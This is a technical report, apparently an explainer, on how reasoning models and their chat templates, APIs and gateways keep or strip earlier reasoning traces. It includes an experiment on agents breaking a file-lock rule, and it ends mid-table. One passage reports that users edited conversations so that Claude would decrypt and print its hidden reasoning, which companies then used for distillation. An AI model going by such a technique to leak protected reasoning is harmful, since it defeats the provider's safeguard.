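# Keeping or removing a model's earlier reasoning in multi-turn and agentic training

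## Reasoning traces, chat templates and the three ways to treat earlier reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first widely known example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public. A *reasoning trace* is the chain of thought that comes before one reply or action. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for a trace (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write). Even trivial requests produce traces, as in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, where a request for a joke used 148 output tokens, 128 of them for reasoning.

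Reasoning traces accumulate over a long conversation, or over a long task in which the model operates other software. Developers have made different choices for different models about whether the model can read its earlier traces again, and some models have a setting that controls this. The choice affects how much a long session costs, how well the model does in it, how training data must be prepared, and how useful the traces are to a person checking them for signs of unwanted behaviour.

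### What the model actually reads

A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the tokens in its current prompt. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* describes the company's programming interface (API) as "stateless", meaning the server keeps no record of earlier requests, so the customer's program must send the whole history again each time. OpenAI offers to store the history for the customer, but the earlier tokens still go into the new prompt, and OpenAI still bills them as input. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to a working memory. The standard size is 200,000 tokens for the Claude models that guide covers.

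Applications store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", but the model needs a single sequence of tokens. Code called the *chat template* converts the list into that sequence, a step called *rendering*. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes a typical case, the template of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each message becomes an opening marker, the role, the text and a closing marker, with any reasoning set between a pair of "think" tags. The template also leaves out some of the reasoning. It finds the latest message that a user actually wrote, keeps the traces after that point and strips the ones before it. An application can therefore store every trace in a conversation while the model receives none of them.

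Traces can also be removed outside the template. Anthropic's servers automatically removed old reasoning for the models in the guide above, even when the customer had sent it. According to an older DeepSeek guide for the deepseek-reasoner model, customers had to remove it themselves, and a request that still contained earlier reasoning returned an error. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat keeping or removing reasoning as a decision split between the client, which edits the visible messages, and the server, which determines whether earlier reasoning returns in the prompt.

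A model may well reread a reasoning trace that nobody outside the provider has read. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide for its current models, the customer receives at most a summary of the reasoning, plus an encrypted copy of the full text. The customer sends that copy back unchanged, and the server decrypts it when it builds the next prompt.

### User turns and steps

Many reasoning models can also make *tool calls*, in which the model outputs a structured request, for instance to run a search or edit a file. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the history, and then the model runs again on the longer prompt. One user question can lead to dozens of these rounds.

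This makes the word "turn" ambiguous. A *user turn* is everything from one real user message up to the next, including all tool calls and results. A *step* is one model output within that turn, consisting of a trace followed by a tool call or a reply. The sample log in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* numbers the steps within each user turn. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model requests today's date (1.1), requests the forecast (1.2) and writes its answer (1.3). The user then asks the same about Guangzhou, and the model requests a forecast (2.1) and answers (2.2). That is two user turns and five steps. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise count a whole loop of tool calls as one turn, although it takes several API requests. Research papers on agents often use "turn" for what is called a step here, so the meaning of "removing the reasoning of earlier turns" depends on which definition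 is used.

Some message formats give tool results the user role, so a template that cut reasoning at the last user-role message would cut in the middle of a task. Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes open models, warns about this in its training documentation and puts the boundary at the last real user query.

### Three treatments, and one example

*Full stripping* removes every earlier trace from the prompt, including those the model wrote between tool calls in the current user turn. *Stripping at user turns* keeps the traces from the current user turn and removes them when a new user message arrives. *Preservation* keeps all traces across tool calls and user messages.

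Suppose a user sends message 1. The model writes trace A (800 tokens) and makes a tool call. After the result comes back, the model writes trace B (400 tokens) and answers. The user then sends message 2. The table shows how many tokens of earlier reasoning the prompt contains at two points in this exchange.

| Moment | Full stripping | Stripping at user turns | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the tool result, before trace B | 0 | 800 | 800 |
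| After user message 2 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

Anyone testing an unfamiliar system needs to check both rows, because stripping at user turns looks the same as preservation after the tool result and the same as full stripping after message 2. In a plain chat without tools, the first row never occurs, so full stripping and stripping at user turns are equivalent. DeepSeek's older guide didn't need to distinguish them because deepseek-reasoner did not support tool calls.

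The tool call, its result and the answer stay in the prompt under all three treatments, so removing earlier reasoning loses only what the model wrote down nowhere else, such as a plan, an intermediate result or a note of what it had already tried. In the weather log, the model's trace for the Guangzhou question already contains today's date, and the model does not request it a second time. DeepSeek keeps old traces when tools are in use, but the date is also in the earlier tool result, so the model could have read it there even if all the earlier reasoning had been removed.

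Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) define reasoning deletion formally in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They write a session as $m = (u_1, r_1, \dots, u_T, r_T)$, where $u_t$ is a user message and $r_t = (c_t, s_t)$ pairs the reasoning $c_t$ with the actions and answer $s_t$. Their deletion operator $D_A$ blanks $c_t$ for every turn $t$ in a set $A$ and leaves $s_t$ unchanged. Preservation corresponds to an empty $A$, and stripping at user turns to $A = \{1, \dots, T-1\}$. Full stripping does not fit the notation because it also removes reasoning within turn $T$, which is still in progress. Li and colleagues keep that turn's reasoning in every condition because, they say, providers reject requests without it. Their "full history deletion" is therefore stripping at user turns, not full stripping.

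Full stripping is sometimes deliberate. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of language-model agents, removed each turn's reasoning before the next turn in one experimental condition. Fireworks AI's serving documentation lists a history setting called "disabled" that empties the think block on recent Qwen models, even while a tool loop is still running. I expect full stripping is more often accidental, though.

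A developer who rebuilds the assistant's message by hand and omits the reasoning field accidentally strips all earlier reasoning, which Fireworks AI warns against. The company behind the M2 model reported seeing such failures often, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It blamed them mostly on a widely used OpenAI interface that has no way to pass reasoning back.

### Two meanings of "interleaved"

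*Interleaved thinking* means writing a new trace between tool calls instead of only once at the start. The idea is older than reasoning models. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted ordinary language models to alternate written reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia lookups, so that the models could track and revise a plan as results came in.

OpenAI uses the term in this sense when it describes its recent models as able to think between tool calls. In the Fireworks AI training documentation, "Interleaved" is instead a history mode that strips earlier reasoning at user turns, and its counterpart is "Preserved". OpenAI's usage concerns what the model writes, while Fireworks AI's concerns what the model later reads. The statement that Willison quoted mixes the two usages by defining interleaved thinking as alternating between reasoning and tool use while carrying the reasoning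 forward.

A model can keep earlier reasoning without interleaved thinking, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. According to Anthropic's context-window guide, this model wrote one trace before its first tool call and no further trace until the next user message. Customers had to return that trace along with the tool result, and the server dropped it only after the loop was over. In the example above, trace B would not exist for such a model, and preservation would carry 800 tokens past message 2 instead of 1,200. An agent can also reason afresh at every step and never see any of that reasoning again, as in the experimental condition of *Computation, Not Memory*. A model that "supports interleaved thinking" could therefore fall under any of the table's three columns.

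### Why the first reasoning models dropped old traces

The original o1 documentation, quoted in a reply in the forum thread *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat Completion API?*, says that the model discards its reasoning tokens from its context after answering, but gives no reason. DeepSeek's guide for deepseek-reasoner had the same rule. *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025) called it widely accepted practice in the industry. The reason providers give most plainly is to save space in the context window, which Anthropic's guide says should be kept for actual conversation content. Without stripping, fifty exchanges like the one in the table would leave 60,000 tokens of old reasoning in a 200,000-token window. The other reason was that a trace was seen as a means of reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 was trained mainly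 on single-turn problems in mathematics, code and science, where the reasoning is no longer needed once the model has answered. Hugging Face adds a worry that "stale" reasoning might carry over into new tasks.

OpenAI says that ordinary conversations with o3 and o4-mini do not need the old reasoning traces because the model "is trained to produce the best output without them". A model trained only on histories without reasoning will cope with such histories, but that leaves open whether another model, trained with its old traces in view, would make good use of them. Tool use led to the first exception. OpenAI told developers to send the reasoning back within a tool loop, though it still discarded reasoning between user turns. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives the equivalent instruction for its open-weight models, which is to drop the reasoning messages once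 the model has delivered a final answer.

### Terms from training and serving

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers show the model finished conversations and adjust its parameters so that each target token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the outputs of the better-scoring attempts more probable. Both depend on rendering, which determines whether the history before each target token contains the earlier traces.

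The *loss mask* marks which tokens of an example count as targets. Goru and colleagues train on the traces and the answers and mask out the user's messages. Masking old traces, unlike stripping them, leaves them in the context, so the model still conditions on them but is not trained to produce them.

A model processes its prompt from left to right, so the intermediate results for each token don't depend on later tokens. A server can store these results in a *prefix cache* and reuse them for the next request, up to the first token where the new prompt differs. It has to compute everything from that token onwards again. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing a reasoning trace invalidates the cache from the point of the deletion, while keeping the trace preserves it.

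In the running example, suppose the server has stored everything up to the answer when message 2 arrives. Under preservation, it processes only the new message. Under stripping at user turns, the new sequence differs from the stored one right after message 1, where trace A used to be, so the server must reprocess the tool call, the result and the answer even though none of them has changed. Full stripping causes the first such break earlier, as soon as the tool result comes back. For o4-mini, OpenAI charged 75 percent less for cached input tokens than for uncached ones, so a shorter prompt can cost more than a longer one, depending on how much text follows the deleted trace and on what the server caches. Wisznia and colleagues work this out in detail. A rendering that only ever adds to the end of the earlier sequence is *prefix-stable*, a property that is also useful in multi-turn reinforcement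 learning, for separate reasons.

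## Finding out what a model and its interface do with earlier reasoning

If a model's weights are public, anyone can run its chat template on a made-up conversation and see exactly which earlier reasoning traces the model would receive. This does not require running the model, because rendering the template is ordinary text processing. With a closed model, a developer has to rely on the provider's documentation, a few fields in the server's responses and the billed token counts.

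### Rendering a test conversation

The template usually comes with the weights. Hugging Face displays it on each model's page, and its guide to Qwen3 includes a short script that downloads `tokenizer_config.json`, extracts the template and uses it to render a list of messages. For its V4 models, DeepSeek instead supplies a Python script, `encoding_dsv4.py`, to render the messages.

The running example from the previous section works well as a test. It consists of message 1, trace A with a tool call, the tool result, trace B with an answer, and message 2. The tester puts a unique nonsense word in each trace and renders the list twice, first only up to the tool result and then in full. If the word from trace A is missing from the first rendering, the system strips fully. If that word appears in the first rendering but neither word appears in the second, the system strips at user turns. If both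 words appear in the second rendering, the system preserves earlier reasoning.

Searching for the words of the earlier reasoning is better than searching for the "think" tags around them, because tags can appear without any reasoning inside. Fireworks AI points out that when preservation is on, the official template for Qwen 3.6 can write an empty think block for an old assistant message that had no reasoning. The test should also declare the same tools as the real application, because at least one model family changes its behaviour when tools are present.

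Developers sometimes revise a template after release, so the tester should note which revision the test used. Fireworks AI tests against a fixed revision, comparing its output with the official template's token by token on single-turn, multi-turn and tool-using conversations. A hosting company may also change the conversation history before the template runs. For Qwen 3.6 and 3.8, Fireworks AI removes reasoning according to the customer's `reasoning_history` setting, and uses the template's default only if the customer sets nothing. The official template therefore shows the model's default behavior, but a particular service may run the model differently.

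### Qwen3's backward scan

Qwen3's template searches backwards through the message list, skipping tool results, until it finds the latest message a user wrote. It keeps only the reasoning traces after that message, so what it keeps depends on how the application labels tool results. For example, an agent might have made two tool calls in response to one request and be about to take its third step. The template keeps the reasoning from the first two steps if the results are labelled as tool results, but drops it if they are labelled as ordinary user messages.

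| Position | Message | Tool results labelled "tool" | Tool results labelled "user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | Scan stops here | Not reached |
| 2 | Trace A and a tool call | Trace kept | Trace stripped |
| 3 | First tool result | Passed over | Not reached |
| 4 | Trace B and a tool call | Trace kept | Trace stripped |
| 5 | Second tool result | Passed over | Scan stops here |

In the right-hand column, the scan stops at the first message it checks. Nothing comes after that message, so the template strips both traces. The same thing happens at every later step, because the newest message is always another tool result with the user label. An agent that makes thirty tool calls this way writes a trace before each one and never sees any of them again. Although the template's rule amounts to stripping at user turns, it strips all of this agent's earlier reasoning and raises no error.

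It is easy to build agents of this kind by accident. In a simple design, the model writes a command in its ordinary reply, and a program runs the command and sends the output back as the next user message. The template exempts user messages that it recognises as tool results, but it does not recognise raw terminal output as one. This follows from the template's rule, and rendering one conversation will confirm it for a particular agent.

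Other interfaces identify the start of a turn in a similar way. Anthropic's format puts tool results inside user messages, but in a block with its own type, and the older Claude models lose their reasoning only when a user message arrives that isn't a tool result. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a guide for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, the server searches from newest to oldest for a user message with ordinary content such as text, and a function response does not count. A client that returned tool output to either service as plain text would start a new turn each time.

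### What open models do when a new user message arrives

All the models in the next table can keep their traces during a tool loop if the application labels tool results correctly. They differ in what happens to those traces at the next user message. Most rows for Qwen, GLM (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and Kimi (from Moonshot AI) follow Fireworks AI's reading of the official templates. The other rows draw on Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus* (the Qwen team's April 2026 announcement of that model), Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and MiniMax (2025), a post by the company behind M2.

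| Model | Earlier traces at a new user message | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Stripped | Hugging Face |
| Qwen 3.5 | Stripped, with no option to keep them | Fireworks AI |
| Qwen 3.6 | Stripped by default in the hosted Plus model; `preserve_thinking=true` keeps them | Alibaba Cloud, Fireworks AI |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Kept by default; stripping available | Fireworks AI |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Stripped | Hugging Face |
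| DeepSeek V4 | Kept if tools are in use, otherwise stripped | DeepSeek, Hugging Face |
| GLM 5.1 and 5.2 | Stripped by default; `clear_thinking=false` keeps them | Fireworks AI |
| GLM 5.3 | Kept by default; `clear_thinking=true` strips them | Fireworks AI |
| Kimi K2.5 | Stripped, with no option to keep them | Fireworks AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Either, set with `preserve_thinking` | Fireworks AI |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Kept, with no option to strip them | Fireworks AI |
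| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax tells clients to return them | MiniMax |
| gpt-oss | Stripped once the model has given a final answer | OpenAI |

Setting `preserve_thinking` to true in Kimi keeps earlier reasoning, while setting `clear_thinking` to true in GLM deletes it, so a developer who moves a configuration from Kimi to GLM can easily get the opposite of what they wanted.

In the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, later models are more likely to keep earlier reasoning. Qwen 3.5 has no option to keep it, 3.6 has an option that is off by default in the hosted version, and 3.8 keeps it by default. Kimi went from always removing it to always keeping it in two releases, but the last of these is a coding model, and Moonshot AI may not do the same with a general one. The evidence is weakest for the newest defaults. The official templates that Fireworks AI checks against don't include GLM 5.3 or Qwen 3.8,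 so anyone relying on those two rows should render the templates themselves.

The MiniMax row is also less certain than it looks. MiniMax asks clients to feed back the reasoning from "prior rounds" and "across turns", which could mean steps within one task or separate user messages. The company is concerned about long chains of tool calls, and removing earlier reasoning only when a new user message arrives would keep it available throughout a chain unless the user interrupts. The test conversation above would distinguish between the two readings.

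A template that keeps every trace may still change the earlier text. In GLM 5.1's preservation mode, adding a new message can change the think wrapper around an older one, so the rendering is not prefix-stable. GLM 5.2 fixed this.

### DeepSeek's change from V3.2 to V4

DeepSeek V3.2 kept its reasoning traces from one tool result to the next but discarded them at each new user message. According to Hugging Face, when a user sent a follow-up after an agent had chained several tool calls, the model had to work out the state of the task again because its accumulated reasoning was gone. V4 keeps the whole reasoning history across user messages if the conversation involves tools. In plain chat, it still drops old reasoning at every user message to keep the context short.

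DeepSeek's guide defines "involving tools" in two ways. In one passage, it depends on whether the model made a tool call between two user messages. In another, every request that carries the `tools` parameter must include all earlier reasoning, whether or not the model used a tool. Fireworks AI follows the second version, checking only whether the conversation declares tools. The two versions give different results when tools are available but the model answers without calling one, which must be common.

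A client can avoid the problem by always sending the reasoning back. DeepSeek's server ignores reasoning it doesn't need, but returns an error (HTTP status 400) if required reasoning is missing. This reverses the rule for the older deepseek-reasoner model, whose server rejected requests that contained reasoning. A program written for that model that deletes the reasoning before each request will fail on V4 as soon as it uses tools.

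### The reasons developers give

Alibaba Cloud recommends `preserve_thinking` for agents because it says the full reasoning context can make the model's decisions more consistent and, in many cases, lowers total token use because the model doesn't repeat earlier reasoning. The original argument for stripping reasoning was that it saved space. Both arguments can be true, because a kept trace adds to the input of every later request but may shorten the output. Alibaba Cloud gives no figures for the token savings, and it leaves the option off by default, which suggests that it did not expect every application to benefit.

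MiniMax argues that plans, hypotheses and intermediate conclusions keep a long task on course, and supports this with its own benchmark comparison, in which M2 scored higher on all five tests with its earlier reasoning kept. Anthropic mentions cache savings during tool use and says that keeping old thinking doesn't hurt Claude's performance. Developers of other models can't assume the same, because Li and colleagues found at least one open model that did slightly better with its earlier reasoning deleted.

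Larger context windows probably made the change easier, though the developers do not present them as the reason. The fifty exchanges in the previous section's example left 60,000 tokens of old reasoning, which is 30 percent of a 200,000-token window but only 6 percent of the million-token windows of Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4. Long contexts also take less computation and memory than they used to. According to Hugging Face, V4-Pro at a million tokens needs 27 percent of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10 percent of the memory for stored intermediate results.

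### Closed interfaces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the templates of their closed models or return the full reasoning as readable text. The client instead gets an encrypted object that it can store and send back. Each company has its own rules for what the client must send back and what then enters the model's context.

| Interface | What the client receives | What it must send back | Reasoning from earlier user turns |
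|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Encrypted or server-stored items, plus a summary on request | All output items, or a reference to the stored response | GPT-5.6 models read it by default; earlier models do not |
| Anthropic, Messages API | Encrypted signature, with a summary or an empty text field | All thinking blocks from the current tool loop, unmodified | Newer models read it by default; older ones do not |
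| Google, Gemini API | Encrypted signature | For Gemini 3, the signature on the first function call of each step in the current turn | The server does not check for it |

**OpenAI.** The company changed its default during 2026. In June, its guide to reasoning models described reasoning tokens as discarded, while the input and output carried over. By November, the guide included a setting called `reasoning.context`. With `current_turn`, the model receives reasoning only from the active turn, and with `all_turns` it also receives any compatible reasoning available from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models use `all_turns` by default, and earlier models use `current_turn`. GPT-6.1 Sol supports both.

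The setting cannot bring back reasoning that the request doesn't include. A client can include it by pointing to the previous response on OpenAI's servers, attaching the request to a stored conversation, or replaying the complete history itself. For requests that OpenAI doesn't store, it tells clients to preserve every output item, and these now include the encrypted reasoning by default. In June, clients had to ask for the encrypted reasoning in each request, and those that didn't had no reasoning to send back.

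Earlier reasoning also carries over only within a model family. The three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, can use each other's reasoning, but switching between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 loses it even with `all_turns` on. Each response includes the mode that was applied, so the setting is easy to check, but you can't tell from it whether any earlier reasoning was available to use.

Some Anthropic models keep reasoning from earlier user turns by default: Opus from version 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only reasoning from the current turn, and the server removes older thinking blocks even if the client sends them. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 therefore have different defaults. Developers can override either default with a context-editing setting.

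The text in a Claude thinking block is a summary written by a different model, and on newer Claude models it is empty unless the customer requests it. The block's `signature` field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, so editing the summary serves no purpose, and a program that deletes blocks with empty text also deletes the reasoning. A program that keeps only blocks of type "thinking" loses any reasoning that arrived as "redacted_thinking", a separate type for passages that Anthropic hides for safety reasons.

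Anthropic charges input tokens only for the blocks the model sees, so developers can use token counts to test whether the server drops old thinking blocks. In a plain chat, the developer sends the same history with and without the old thinking blocks and compares the input token counts. If the counts match, the server dropped the blocks. Asking the model what it was thinking earlier is a much poorer test, because it can produce a plausible account from the visible messages alone, and several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their reasoning in a reply.

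Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer guide describes a newer check on whether the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote a reasoning block. If they have changed, the server rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the affected blocks and lists them in the response. The name can be confusing because Fireworks AI uses "preserved" to mean keeping traces across user turns, while Anthropic's check can remove them.

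Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* help article gives the reason. Users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation that precedes an encrypted block, and companies were using such techniques to train their own models on that reasoning (distillation). The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

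Ordinary agents make the same edits for harmless reasons. Some put the current time into the system prompt on every request. Others add a reminder after a tool result and remove it one step later, or replace old messages with a summary while keeping the recent ones word for word. All of these edits invalidate the thinking that comes after them. Anthropic offers substitutes that leave the earlier text unchanged, such as system messages in the middle of a conversation. Its server-side context editing also does not count as a change. Anthropic advises against dropping thinking blocks as a permanent solution because the model may write much more output.

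Google's Gemini API attaches signatures to particular parts of a response. If the model calls several functions at once, only the first call has a signature, and the client must return it in exactly the same place. Gemini 3 requests fail with a 400 error if a required signature from the current turn is missing. Google does not validate signatures from earlier turns or those on ordinary text replies, but it recommends returning the ones on text and warns that performance may suffer otherwise.

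A request can pass validation without returning the model's earlier reasoning. Google provides dummy signatures for function calls that another model or the client produced, and a request with a dummy signature passes validation even though it carries no reasoning for that call.

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* includes a table of four provider policies, but two of its rows no longer describe current models. Li and colleagues write that DeepSeek ignores reasoning sent back to it and advises customers to discard it, which is true of V4 only in conversations without tools. They also write that Anthropic's server removes reasoning from old turns, which is true of the older Claude models but not the current ones.

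### How traces get lost on the way

Earlier reasoning is often lost before the request reaches the model's provider. MiniMax blamed M2's lost reasoning on OpenAI's Chat Completions, a widely used format for language-model requests. Companies that imitate the format have added their own reasoning fields. DeepSeek and Fireworks AI use `reasoning_content`, MiniMax uses `reasoning_details`, and Google puts its signature inside the tool call, in `extra_content`. A general-purpose client that copies only the standard fields of each message and tool call loses the reasoning with all four companies.

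To use tools with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, developers must use OpenAI's Responses API, which can carry earlier reasoning. But a format that has room for reasoning doesn't ensure that applications include it. MiniMax found that many applications using Anthropic's format, which has a place for thinking blocks, left out the reasoning from previous turns.

Traces can also go missing at a gateway (or proxy), which accepts requests in one format and forwards them to models from several companies, so it has to translate each company's reasoning field into the others. HelixML's *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures* (2026) describes a failure caused by a missing translation. The model requested a function, the client sent the result, and Google's server rejected the request with a 400 error and no useful explanation. HelixML fixed this by caching the signatures in its software. OpenRouter,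 a large gateway, now passes on OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting for GPT-5.6 and newer models, but `all_turns` works there only if the client includes the earlier reasoning in its input.

A gateway cannot translate reasoning that the receiving model cannot decrypt. Li and colleagues describe reasoning as normally being deleted completely when a request moves from one company's model to another's. Reasoning can also be lost between models from the same company. A conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses its earlier reasoning, but moving the other way on Anthropic's own API keeps it. An application that falls back to a cheaper or less restricted model mid-task may therefore lose the earlier reasoning even if its own code hasn't changed. Anthropic advises clients to keep sending the reasoning blocks anyway, because switching back later can make them readable again.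 On four recent models, including Fable 5.2, the blocks also work only in the account that created them or a linked one, so a saved transcript can lose its reasoning when a colleague with an unlinked account continues it.

The HelixML failure was at least visible. Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V4 reject incomplete requests during tool use, which forces the developer to find the fault. An open model behind a template has no such check and answers from the shorter history. For these systems, the developer can reuse the nonsense words from the rendering test and look for them in the stored conversation, in the request as it leaves the application, in the request as the gateway forwards it, and in the final prompt. The reasoning was lost between the last place where the words appear and the first where they don't. If the reasoning is encrypted, the developer can follow its signature through the same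 stages up to the provider's server, but after that has only the provider's reports and the token counts.

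## What earlier reasoning contributes to later turns and tool calls

Earlier reasoning traces could serve as a memory, letting the model look up a conclusion instead of reaching it again. But a reasoning model usually writes a new trace before every reply and tool call. If the facts behind the earlier conclusion are still in the prompt, the new trace can reach it again, and the old trace only takes up space.

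### The file-lock experiment

*Computation, Not Memory*, an October 2026 paper by Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi of the University of Toronto, tests this directly. Their agent operates a small file system with three log files and report.txt, each locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It issues one command per step, for at most eight steps.

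The first message lists the state of every lock. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it was, but not whether it is now locked. To work that out, the agent has to combine the file's initial state with flips from different steps. Everything it needs stays in the prompt in every condition, and a simple program that replays the history always gets the right answer.

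Mouseli and Moayedi separately varied whether the model reasons before a command and how much of its own earlier output it can still read. The model could read only its earlier commands, the commands and the visible reply text around them (often a short note such as "beta.log is unlocked"), or both of these and the full reasoning traces. This report calls the first two settings full stripping and the third preservation. The experiment sends the file system's output as ordinary user messages, so Qwen3's template would have stripped every trace. To keep the traces, the researchers had to write them into the history as plain text.

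The violation rate $V$ is the number of attempts to move or delete a locked file, divided by all attempts to move or delete a file that was still in the logs folder. The effects of generating and retaining reasoning are then

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning, commands}) - V(\text{reasoning, commands})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasoning, commands}) - V(\text{reasoning, full traces})$$

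Neither condition in $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ keeps old traces, and both conditions in $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ include fresh reasoning. The table gives the violation rates.

| Before each command | Earlier output in the prompt | Qwen3-8B, 8 steps | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 steps | Qwen3-8B, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
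| Reasoning | Commands and reply text | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Commands, reply text and traces | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B over eight steps, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining that reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 95 percent confidence, the effect of retaining reasoning was at most 7.6 percent of the effect of generating it. The same bound for Qwen3.5-9B is 44 percent, so the experiment does not rule out a sizeable contribution from retained reasoning in that model.

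Old traces did help Qwen3.5-9B in another way. It completed the whole task in 65 percent of episodes with its old traces and 53 percent without them, mainly because it less often omitted the final step of locking report.txt. Every prompt included the instruction to lock the file, and the researchers did not check whether the old traces had repeated it. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 76 percent of episodes with or without its old traces.

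Qwen3-8B also wrote less new reasoning with its old traces in the prompt, about 3,600 characters per step compared with about 8,300 without them. This fits Alibaba Cloud's claim that models repeat less of their reasoning when they can read what they wrote earlier. However, keeping the traces adds several thousand characters to the prompt at each step.

### Longer episodes and steps without fresh reasoning

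The right-hand column of the table comes from a second run with sixteen steps and seven toggles. In this run, old traces helped even though the model also reasoned at every step. The violation rate fell from 4.8 percent under the template's default to 1.7 percent with full traces, and task success rose from 67 to 75 percent. Keeping only the reply text had no effect, so the benefit must have come from the traces themselves. The counts are small (27 violations against 9), and Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test why keeping traces helped in the longer episodes. One possible reason is that a model with more toggles to replay has more chances to make a mistake, and a recent trace lets it start replaying from a later point. If so, the benefit could be larger for agents that run for hundreds of steps, but this experiment didn't test episodes longer than sixteen.

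Old reasoning also helps on steps where the model doesn't reason. The researchers took 400 saved decisions per model and asked for the next command without any new reasoning. Qwen3-8B made 5.25 violations per 100 decisions when it could read only its old commands, 1.5 when it could also read its reply text, and 1.25 with the full traces. For Qwen3.5-9B the figures were 9.75, 1.0 and 1.25. The reply text therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Some of the improvement came from caution. Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files with full traces but no new reasoning, compared with 67 with new reasoning but no old traces.

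Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not reason between tool calls, was in this position for most of a long tool loop.

Old traces can also serve as examples that keep a model reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests models that keep a running sum over many turns. Ordinary models told to think step by step stopped after a few turns, because they began to copy the bare answers in their history. The researchers had to leave the old reasoning in the prompt to prevent this. Models with a built-in thinking mode kept reasoning even with their traces removed. Mouseli and Moayedi saw a similar contrast within one model, Qwen3-8B. In a plain-text format without think blocks, it wrote almost no reasoning on 87 percent of steps when its history showed only commands, but in its normal chat format it reasoned on every step. A developer who builds a ReAct-style agent from an ordinary model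 should therefore be more careful about deleting reasoning than one who uses a reasoning model.

### Notes that go out of date

A note records the state of the world when the model wrote it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when that state changes. They selected saved histories in which the agent's reply text correctly described whether a file was locked and nothing had happened to that file since. They asked the model for each history's next command twice, once with an announcement that the background job had just toggled the lock and once without. For each model, they used 75 histories in which the toggle locked the file and 75 in which it unlocked it.

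Correct notes helped an agent that did not reason. When the last note described a file as locked, Qwen3-8B tried to move the file in 3 of 75 cases, compared with 19 when it couldn't read its notes. Outdated notes harmed Qwen3-8B. When the last note described the file as unlocked but the toggle had just locked it, the model moved the file in 31 cases with its notes and 10 without them. Outdated notes did not harm Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the newly locked file in 17 cases with its notes and 20 without them.

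Fresh reasoning made both models more responsive to the toggle. The researchers measured this with *update sensitivity*, the change in how often the agent moves the file after the toggle, which is positive if the change is in the right direction. An agent that always switched correctly would score 1, and one that ignored the toggle would score 0. With notes in the prompt, fresh reasoning raised update sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

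Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. One of the researchers read all 21 traces and found that the same file had also been toggled earlier in each one. In eleven of them, the model wrote that the file had toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. In a rerun, numbering the announcements by step cut these errors from 26 to 13. The errors seem to come more from miscounting events than from wrongly trusting an old note. The notes did not hurt a model that reasoned, as Qwen3-8B's update sensitivity was 0.14 higher with its notes than without them.

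These notes were in the visible replies, which stay in the prompt under all three treatments, so stripping old traces won't protect an agent from outdated statements in its own replies. An outdated conclusion in a hidden trace may well have the same effect as the notes, but the experiment did not test that.

### Swapping the reasoning between histories

Fresh reasoning might help because of its content, or only because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it acts. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied the text immediately before the command. The table shows how many of the attempted moves and deletions broke the rule.

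| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, one for each token of the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
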